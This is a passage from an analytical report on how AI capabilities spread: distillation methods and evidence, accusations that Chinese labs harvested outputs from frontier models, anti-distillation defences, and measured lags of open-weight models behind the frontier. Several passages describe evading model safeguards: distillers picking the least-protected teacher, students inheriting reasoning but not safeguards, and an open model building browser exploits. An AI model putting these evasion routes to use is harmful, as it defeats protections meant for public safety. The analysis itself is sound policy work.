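The last stage is reinforcement learning, the method DeepSeek used for R1, in which the student learns from attempts at many tasks. Lambert points out in the Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that these attempts have to be the student's own and that generating them takes most of the compute. A teacher can write the tasks or grade the attempts, but a follower still has to run this stage itself.

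### Full probabilities and plain text

Distillation originally meant something more precise. Let p_T(v) and p_S(v) be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to a possible next token v. A developer who has the teacher's weights can train the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities by minimising

L_full = −Σᵥ p_T(v) log p_S(v).

A developer who can only buy text sees a single token y, which the teacher picked according to its probabilities, and minimises

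L_text = −log p_S(y).

Suppose the teacher gives "rise" a probability of 60%, "grow" 30% and all other tokens 10% combined. A student trained on the full probabilities gets all of them from one example. A student trained on text gets only one of the tokens from each example, so it needs many similar examples to learn the proportions. Averaged over many samples, the two losses are equal, so training on text has the same target but is noisier.

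Companies that sell access to their models don't provide full probabilities, so the precise method works only with a developer's own models or open-weight ones. On-policy distillation, a newer technique, has the same limit because the teacher must supply probabilities for each token in an answer the student generates. Lambert notes that developers increasingly rely on this technique, sometimes with several teachers.

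*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., Apple, 2025) identifies when training a student model on a teacher's probabilities works better than ordinary training. It works better if the teacher already exists or will serve many students, and the student's compute budget stays below a limit that grows with the student's size. Ordinary training is usually better if a developer would have to train a teacher for just one student. A follower who buys answers from a finished frontier model benefits because somebody else has paid to train the teacher. But the follower gets only text, whereas the students in the study learned from probabilities.

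The same study found that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student if the gap in ability is too wide. Lambert writes that the teams behind the leading open reasoning datasets have similarly struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better.

### What students have gained

Early results were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but standard tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's style but little of its factual accuracy, and had hardly improved on tasks the data didn't cover. The researchers concluded that developers of open models would gain more from building better base models.

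Reasoning traces gave much better results. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models and released them with R1. Epoch AI compares R1 with four students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
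| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within about seven points of R1 on AIME, although R1 has about 20 times as many parameters (671 billion in total). The smallest student's score was most of R1's on MATH, which has easier problems, but little more than a third of R1's on AIME. It scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA Diamond. These tests have definite right answers, so a convincing style can't explain the gains as it did in 2023.

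Epoch AI estimates that the training required around 4 billion tokens of data. One pass over that much text with a 32-billion-parameter student takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost about $2,000 at the chip prices used earlier. Pretraining a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens would take 2,500 times as much compute. The students became strong at mathematics cheaply only because Alibaba had already paid for the base models.

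The overall compute savings from distillation are harder to estimate. Epoch AI infers from the Qwen students that distillation cuts the pretraining compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. This large difference suggests that the students improved most at the kind of problem in their training data. Epoch AI also uses two other cases as broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper bound on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, and human voters preferred the full model only about 56% of the time, but the mini models are worse at recalling facts.

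From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation helps a follower as much as having several times more compute would. It doubts that a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

If "several times" means three to five times, distillation would let a follower afford a given result 12 to 18 months sooner when training costs otherwise fall threefold a year, or six to eight months sooner when they fall tenfold. Muon's saving was worth one to four months at the slower rate. Distillation would also shrink a tenfold gap in effective compute to between twofold and 3.3-fold, because the leader gains little from its own answers. These figures are rough, and they hold only while the leader sells access to a suitable teacher model.

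### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI has complained about unauthorised distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. DeepSeek had earlier denied part of this. In 2025, Scientific American reported that DeepSeek had told the referees of its R1 paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledged, however, that its base model had been trained on web pages that contained AI-generated text.

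Anthropic made its first accusations the same month. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, extends the accusations to seven companies, with much larger numbers:

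| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
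| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

The September figures total about 190 million exchanges, but that is not the number of training examples. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers, and kept some of those answers for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up data it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own research software.

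Also in September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the value of the data DeepSeek took from other models.

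Anthropic and the agencies have records that outsiders can't examine, and their accounts agree on five of the companies, so large-scale distillation probably took place. Anthropic does have a stake, since it competes with the accused companies and campaigns for export controls against China.

Some details of the advisory are doubtful. It lists 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1's release in January 2025 and could only have helped with later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. The agencies also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks the timing makes it likely that Fable 5 had no effect on that model. The only attempt to distill Fable that Anthropic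 described in September was by Zhipu, which gave up when Fable's safeguards got in the way.

### How much of the followers' progress it explains

The three agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale is weak evidence of importance, because how much an answer helps the student model depends on what that model could already do.

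Lambert has estimated how much training data Anthropic's February figures represent. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 team used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and Lambert considers ten times as much reasonable, so the data could have meaningfully improved the two companies' models. In Interconnects, Lambert dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. On the same assumption, they would total 1.5 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, close to what it took to distill R1 into the Qwen models. That amount isn't trivial, but DeepSeek's models could already reason well by then and had less to learn from it.

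Lambert thinks distillation mainly gives a model a start in a new area. For example, American models are far ahead on the physics benchmark CritPt. A follower could collect frontier models' answers to similar problems and fine-tune on them. Its model would then solve enough problems for reinforcement learning to work, which it can't do if there are no successes to reward. The follower would still have to generate and filter more data and run reinforcement learning at scale, and Lambert expects these steps to account for a growing share of the final performance.

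DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no supervised examples, which shows that in some areas a model can improve without first training on a stronger model's outputs. Other models may still have influenced R1-Zero, because its base model, V3, had probably seen some AI-generated text on the web, and the agencies allege that DeepSeek also used distilled data for V3. Even so, R1-Zero's large gain in mathematics came from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Mathematics suits this method unusually well, and a model that has to operate software for hours may depend more on examples.

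A case from 2026 also suggests that reinforcement learning adds a lot. Cognition, an American company that sells a programming agent, started from a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that after further training the model scored 42.3% on FrontierCode, Cognition's own programming benchmark, compared with 30.1% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code and 43.0% for GPT-5.5. On Terminal-Bench, which Cognition didn't create, its model led Kimi K2.7 Code by less, 81.5% to 72.7%. Better data contributed to the gains, so they don't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

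Another view is that distillation mostly makes up for a lack of data. Interconnected, a separate technology newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, reports that American developers buy worked examples from specialised firms that pay experts to write and grade them. China has no comparable industry, and one Chinese team that tried local suppliers found the quality poor, so distillation serves as a quick substitute. The author expects that if American companies cut off distillation, the setback would be temporary while Chinese suppliers caught up, because organising human experts is much easier than building advanced chip-making machines.

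The same author argued that small independent laboratories need distillation most, because companies such as Alibaba and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses. About three months later, Anthropic attributed the largest distillation campaign to Alibaba and a smaller one to Xiaomi. Either their own data was a poor substitute for a frontier model's reasoning, or distillation was so cheap that they chose it anyway.

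People also disagree about whether distillation can make a student model better than its teacher. Interconnected says a student can never be more capable than its teacher. Lambert offers a counterexample from Anthropic, where a mid-sized Claude Sonnet model was for a time better than the larger Opus. Lambert thinks this was largely because Sonnet had learned from Opus. Supervised fine-tuning alone trains a student to copy its teacher's answers, so it does little to help the student surpass them. But filtering removes the teacher's mistakes, and reinforcement learning then rewards any method that works, including ones the teacher never used.

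Toner (2026) took a middle position in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, citing strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models but calling distillation "far from the only factor" in their progress. Toner's view fits the evidence better than the agencies' description does. But Lambert may underrate how much time distillation saves. Starting with a stronger model's outputs can save a company months of work on prompts, examples and graders, even if it adds only a few points to the final score, and saving those months can speed diffusion. A follower can also begin collecting data almost immediately. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

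Measuring how much the harvested data improved Qwen or Kimi would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the data and one without. The accused companies could run this comparison, but the disclosures don't include one. They give the number and purpose of the exchanges, which isn't enough to determine the effect on the models. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further.

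Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation from a frontier model could help a student model reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. The student apparently picks up the teacher's better general reasoning but not its safeguards, because it learns to solve problems and some of the safeguards are separate systems that monitor the teacher's traffic.

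### Defences and how to judge them

A developer can make its model's answers less useful for training, block suspicious requests or close the accounts behind them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that a combination of these measures has cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90% to 99%. A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), specifies that the figure counts reasoning tokens.

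Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. Even a large reduction could leave enough data to be useful. If a follower had been collecting 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, a 90% cut would leave 15 billion to 40 billion, several times what R1's students needed. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 billion to 4 billion. The defence would start to hinder the follower only near the top of Anthropic's range, unless a modern student needs much more data than the Qwen models did.

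Hiding a model's full reasoning reduces what a student model learns from it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that Anthropic trained one student on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of them. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and the second scored 71.8%, which means it failed about 44% more of the tasks. The second student still solved most of them, but without the base model's score, nobody can tell how much Claude's summaries contributed.

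OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a report of 20 November summarised by O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, found the same pattern. Student models trained on exact traces for programming and defensive security outperformed those trained on summaries. In an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, one attempt in 500 still works, so the protection also depends on making repeated attempts expensive, and Anthropic now charges for most of the requests it blocks.

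These measures have drawbacks for honest users. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the reasoning often shows the first sign that an autonomous agent is going wrong. According to 许, Anthropic said publicly that it had given up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic and that some developers had to update their software. A company with weaker finances might value the distillers' money more than the protection.

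Distillers can also move to another teacher. According to Anthropic, after giving up on Fable, Zhipu turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to a rival American company's best model because its employees judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Distillers can choose whichever good teacher is least protected, including open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

The next generation of follower models will be a better test of how much distillation matters than the volume of blocked traffic. If distillation is the core of Chinese developers' progress and the defences work, models that rely on data collected after October 2026 should fall further behind the frontier. The effect should be strongest in areas such as long programming tasks, where good reasoning traces are hard to get elsewhere, and weakest in mathematics, where a model can learn from its own attempts. If distillation is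 mainly a shortcut, the followers should lose a few months and then resume their earlier pace.

Even that test will be hard to interpret. Companies can reuse old data for some time, so models released in the first months after the defences take effect may show no slowdown. Chip supplies will also change over the same period, and a company that falls behind for lack of chips would look much like one that has lost access to a stronger model's outputs. Comparing several companies would help, particularly if those that had relied most on American models slowed down more than others with similar compute.

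### Distillation compared with races

A distilled dataset transfers what one teacher model can do on one set of prompts. A race result such as Muon is a general method that developers can use for any language model, including one better than any that exists today. For a follower that wants to match a known capability soon, distillation looks considerably more valuable, since Epoch AI's tentative estimate of a several-fold saving far exceeds Muon's 1.1- to 1.4-fold. Distillation also narrows the follower's gap to the leader, whereas the leader gets the full benefit of published race results too.

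However, distillation depends on access to the leader's models, which the leader can restrict, whereas nobody can take back a published training script. Distillation keeps working if the leader stops training new models but still sells the old ones, and it ends if the leader keeps its best models private.

The two routes can reinforce each other, though cheaper training does little for the fine-tuning stage. At the chip prices used earlier, training a student with 32 billion active parameters costs about $0.50 per million tokens. If a million tokens of a frontier model's output cost $10, halving the cost of training would save the follower only about 2% of the total. Most of the benefit comes in pretraining, where the same budget would buy a stronger base model that can learn more from the same answers. Reinforcement learning benefits less because it consists largely of generating text, while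 the speedrun rewards faster training.

NanoGPT Slowrun, the race to learn the most from a fixed amount of text, may therefore be more relevant here than the speedrun. A follower with a limited stock of harvested reasoning also needs to learn as much as possible from it, and Slowrun's methods would become more useful to that follower as the leaders' defences improve. Nobody has shown that these methods carry over from small models trained on web pages to large ones trained on reasoning traces.

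Open-weight releases spread both further. Once a follower publishes a model improved by distillation, other developers can download it and either train it further, as Cognition did with Kimi, or distill it using its full output probabilities, which the frontier developer never released for the original teacher. The frontier developer's defences have no effect on this second step.

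## How far behind the frontier other developers are

Developers behind the frontier can catch up by reproducing a result, distilling a stronger model or downloading published weights. Their lag is the time between the first frontier model to reach a given level and the first follower model to match it. Estimates since 2025 range from about two to ten months, largely because researchers use different tests and different rules for what counts as a match.

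### Computing the lag of one model

To compute a lag, a researcher needs a common scale, a date for each model and a rule for when the follower has caught up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first proprietary model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days.

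The lag also depends on which date is used. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, so customers who didn't need the weights waited only 52 days. On 3 December, when Raschka published the comparison, Kimi was still the best open-weight model, and the frontier had passed its score 93 days earlier. Counted this way, the lag grows by one day every day until the next leading open-weight release. If such releases come every T months and each is L months behind on its first day, the lag averages L + T/2 months. With a release every three months, the average lag is a month and a half longer than the lag at release.

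The gap also depends on which follower is measured. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on 1 December. It scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

All these figures measure past lags. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index on 3 December with a score of 368, and nobody can yet measure how long an open-weight model will take to reach it.

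### How the main estimates work

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In October 2025, Epoch AI used it to compare the best open-weight models since 2023 with the best models overall. The open-weight models trailed by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap varied a lot and sometimes fell to zero. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model at the time, although Raschka puts it 71 days behind.

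In May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model for each day of the year and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. The rise from the earlier figure does not show that the lag grew, because four months lies well inside the earlier interval and the method had changed.

The rule for ties makes a bigger difference. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. If its score has to be strictly higher, the average lag grows from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so Kimi K2.6 can count as having caught up under the lenient rule.

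CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school testing. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, chosen so that the probability of success,

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))),

fits the observed results as closely as possible. Its five domains, which include cyber security and mathematics, count equally. In May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

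Two other estimates cover only cyber security. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a separate cyber index, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in October 2026.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
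|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with a strict rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five domains | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, at release | 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 175 for Ergo |

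These estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, except CAISI's, which compares Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are now nearly the same because, as Epoch AI notes, almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight. They differed more in the past. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 on the index until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months.

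### One model with several lags

Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters, because several groups examined it.

| Test | Level of GLM-5.2 | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's own coding comparison | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
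| CAISI's overall measure | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Zhipu's claim is the hardest to accept. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. The two government institutes' agreement on cyber skills is more convincing because they used different tasks.

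The lag is longer on the simulated attacks than on the short tasks. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. If it lost track of the plan, the lag on work that takes hours or days is longer than the lag measured on short tasks.

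### Public and private tests

A developer can train a model for a public test, either deliberately or by using similar tasks in training, and the score then overstates the model's general ability. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the frontier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. On a public test of school mathematics, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The scores were 44% and 78% on PortBench, and 46% and 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles whose questions are only partly secret.

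The same pattern appears across 17 benchmarks. The lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each score. In spring 2026, open models were about four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Training for the test probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The private tests include more unusual kinds of reasoning, and strong models score near 100% on several of the public tests, which hides any remaining gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, where faulty settings can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek's model on its own servers, and reproduced one of the scores DeepSeek published.

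Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, adds an economic explanation. Leading American laboratories pay very large sums for new training environments, which are sets of automatically graded tasks. Followers, many of them Chinese, buy the same environments later at a steep discount, so they can keep up on benchmarks that resemble the environments available for purchase. Lambert expects followers to have more difficulty in accounting, law and healthcare, where the data are more private and good benchmarks are scarce. The lag in those fields could be longer than any in the table.

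Different indexes also rank the same models differently because they weight skills differently. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on another of its scales, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58. Claude Fable 5.1, which Kimi K3.1 Pro only matched in Raschka's calculation, had 53. Estimates for Kimi K3 also differ. Raschka's method puts it 95 days behind, but thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated at least four months, with a median guess of six, partly because the model seemed weaker in practice than on benchmarks.

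Four to eight months is a reasonable summary of other developers' lag behind the frontier in 2026, based on tests they didn't choose. The shorter lags come from public tests or from measuring on release day.

### Whether the lag is growing

The sources disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. AISI's July 2026 figure for the lag in cyber capabilities is shorter than the six to ten months it found through most of 2025. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, read CAISI's trend lines as showing a widening gap. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

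Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to reconcile these findings in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They argue that the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading laboratory finds a new approach and closing as others work out how it did so. By their calculation, open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed model of the reasoning era (from OpenAI's o1-preview to DeepSeek's updated R1). They took 4.8 months in the era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools (from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.6).

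Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. Three eras are weak evidence for such a trend, and the result depends on which model starts the third. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open models took six months to match it. If the third era starts with GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by only about 30%. The idea of cycles is better supported than the halving, and it means two researchers can find opposite trends by measuring at different points in a cycle.

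The gap between open and closed models may already be widening again. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months came from open models that matched closed ones from before those jumps, so it can't be used to predict how soon open models will match the newer ones. Epoch AI's later figure of six to seven months is consistent with a widening gap, but it comes from different tests.

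### Unreleased models

All these lags start when a leading model becomes available to outsiders, which can be long after its developer has the capability. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate that Claude Fable 5 was released 114 days after Mythos finished training, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026.

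Followers have delays of their own, so the lag between the developers themselves is

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Ergo matched Fable 5 after 175 days. Counting from mid-February instead would put Amazon 289 days behind, minus any time it spent testing Ergo before release. The 175-day lag would be correct if both companies had waited equally long to release their models.

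Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and a model without public test results can't enter its index. Measured lags therefore tend to understate how far ahead the leaders are. The lag can even appear to shrink when a leader withholds its best model, because followers keep improving while the best public model stays the same.

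The bias matters less for studying how capabilities spread than for judging who is ahead. Followers can't distill a model they can't query, and they may not know that its capabilities are possible, so much of the copying starts only when the leader shows what the model can do.

### What a lag of a few months is worth

A lag of a given number of months is a larger capability gap when progress is faster. In November 2026, METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months, where length is the time a skilled person would need. At that rate, a model L months behind the frontier handles tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(L/3.6), which is about 2.2 for a four-month lag and 3.8 for a seven-month lag. If the frontier model can do a 24-hour task, a model four months behind can do a task of about 11 hours, and one seven months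 behind can do a task of about six hours.

METR estimated that task length doubled every seven months in earlier years, so a four-month lag then meant only a 1.5-fold difference. Epoch AI found that several other measures of AI progress also sped up around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, although the speedup may be smaller for work that is hard to check automatically. A developer that has stayed four months behind has therefore fallen further behind in capability.

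However, a model can be far behind the frontier and still be good enough for a particular purpose, such as writing browser exploits. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

### From a few developers to many users

Very few organisations can train a near-frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the chip prices used earlier, the final run would cost about $15 million. If final runs make up 12% to 23% of research compute, as they did at Z.ai and MiniMax, Moonshot would need roughly $60 million to $120 million for research compute, before paying its staff. The lag of four to eight months applies to a small group of companies with such budgets, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu,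 Alibaba and Amazon.

Everyone else depends on one of those companies publishing its weights, and then pays only to run the model. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At eight bits each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Renting that many costs about $50 to $105 an hour, which a small company or a criminal group could afford for a while.

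Most users don't have to run such a model themselves, because hosting companies do it for them. One host, Fireworks, handles over 40 trillion tokens a day across the models it offers, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The prices are often low. AISI calculates that, at advertised rates, one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

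A person who wants a model on a home computer, where no company can watch, has to wait longer, up to about a year.

Capabilities held by a few developers reach many users when a developer decides to publish a model's weights, and some developers publish some models but not others. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only as a service. In Epoch AI's data, Muse Spark scored 155.1, just below the 155.3 that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached two months earlier. If Meta had published its weights, the strict lag of open-weight models would have dropped to about two months that day, compared with an average of six. No training method in this report could have reduced the lag so much so quickly. Alibaba also offers some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only as services while publishing others.

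Developers can also weaken a model before publishing it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Moonshot may therefore have been closer to the frontier at that skill than its published model was. But anyone with the weights can try to train the ability back in.

### How much of the speed races can explain

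The contribution of training-efficiency races to the lag depends on who benefits from them. Suppose that capability follows effective compute, and that the leader's effective compute grows G-fold a year. A follower with R times less effective compute is then 12 × ln(R)/ln(G) months behind. If a published method helps the follower g times as much as it helps the leader, R falls to R/g, and the lag shrinks by

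months saved = 12 × ln(g) / ln(G).

G would be 12 if training compute grew fourfold a year and methods improved threefold a year. This is an assumption, so the table also gives a slower and a faster rate.

| Follower's extra gain (g) | G = 5 | G = 12 | G = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal benefit) | 0 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| 1.1 | 0.7 months | 0.5 months | 0.3 months |
| 1.5 | 3.0 months | 2.0 months | 1.2 months |
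| 2 | 5.2 months | 3.3 months | 2.1 months |

A method that helps the leader and the follower equally doesn't change how far behind the follower is, just as it doesn't change the compute gap. The savings in the table are smaller than those given earlier for the same methods because the earlier figures were for a fixed follower budget, while here that budget grows along with the leader's.

Races would shorten the lag most if the leaders had already found every winning method in private. Publication would then help only the followers, and g would equal each method's full saving. At a G of 12, Muon's 1.1- to 1.4-fold saving would shorten the lag by about half a month to a month and a half. All the methods that speedrun entrants invented up to March 2026 gave a 1.6-fold speedup, which would shorten it by 2.3 months. Followers would gain that much only if every method worked at full scale and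 they could not have found any of them on their own. Neither condition is likely, and the leaders probably learn something from the races too, so a reduction of zero to one month is more plausible.

The measured lags suggest that something else helps followers much more. With a tenfold gap in compute and a G of 12, a follower should be 11 months behind. A lag of four to eight months implies an effective-compute gap of only 2.3-fold to 5.2-fold, so followers appear to make up a factor of two to four. Distillation could account for all of that factor, since Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it is equivalent to several times more compute. Training for public tests and avoiding the leader's failed experiments would also contribute.

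Comparing Kimi K2.5 with GPT-5 leads to a similar conclusion. Kimi came out less than six months later, scored 148.2 against GPT-5's 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, and used about an eleventh of the compute. If methods become three to ten times more efficient each year, general progress over that time would account for a factor of 1.7 to 3. The remaining factor of four to seven is far more than Muon can explain. Part of it may be error, however, because the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative.

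Recent gains have also come from post-training, which the speedrun leaves out. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training compute, mainly for reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. This cut Moonshot's lag behind the frontier at release from 95 days to 64. A faster way to pretrain a small model on web text can't have contributed much to that improvement.

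The lag has stayed at a few months since the speedrun began in May 2024, but this neither proves nor rules out an effect from the races. The leaders' growing budgets lengthen the lag, while distillation and copied methods shorten it. Without the races, it might have grown by a few weeks, but nobody can observe what would have happened. An effect of that size would also be too small to detect, since changing the rule for ties moves Epoch AI's estimate by two months and changing the tests moved DeepSeek's lag by six months.

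Comparing followers that adopted a race method at different times would be more informative. Moonshot and Zhipu were using Muon in 2025, while DeepSeek adopted it for V4 in 2026. CAISI still placed V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly the usual gap for the leading Chinese models in CAISI's data. If Muon had saved DeepSeek several months, the gap should have been shorter, unless something else held the company back. A saving of a few weeks would have been too small to detect.

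## What faster diffusion means for nonproliferation

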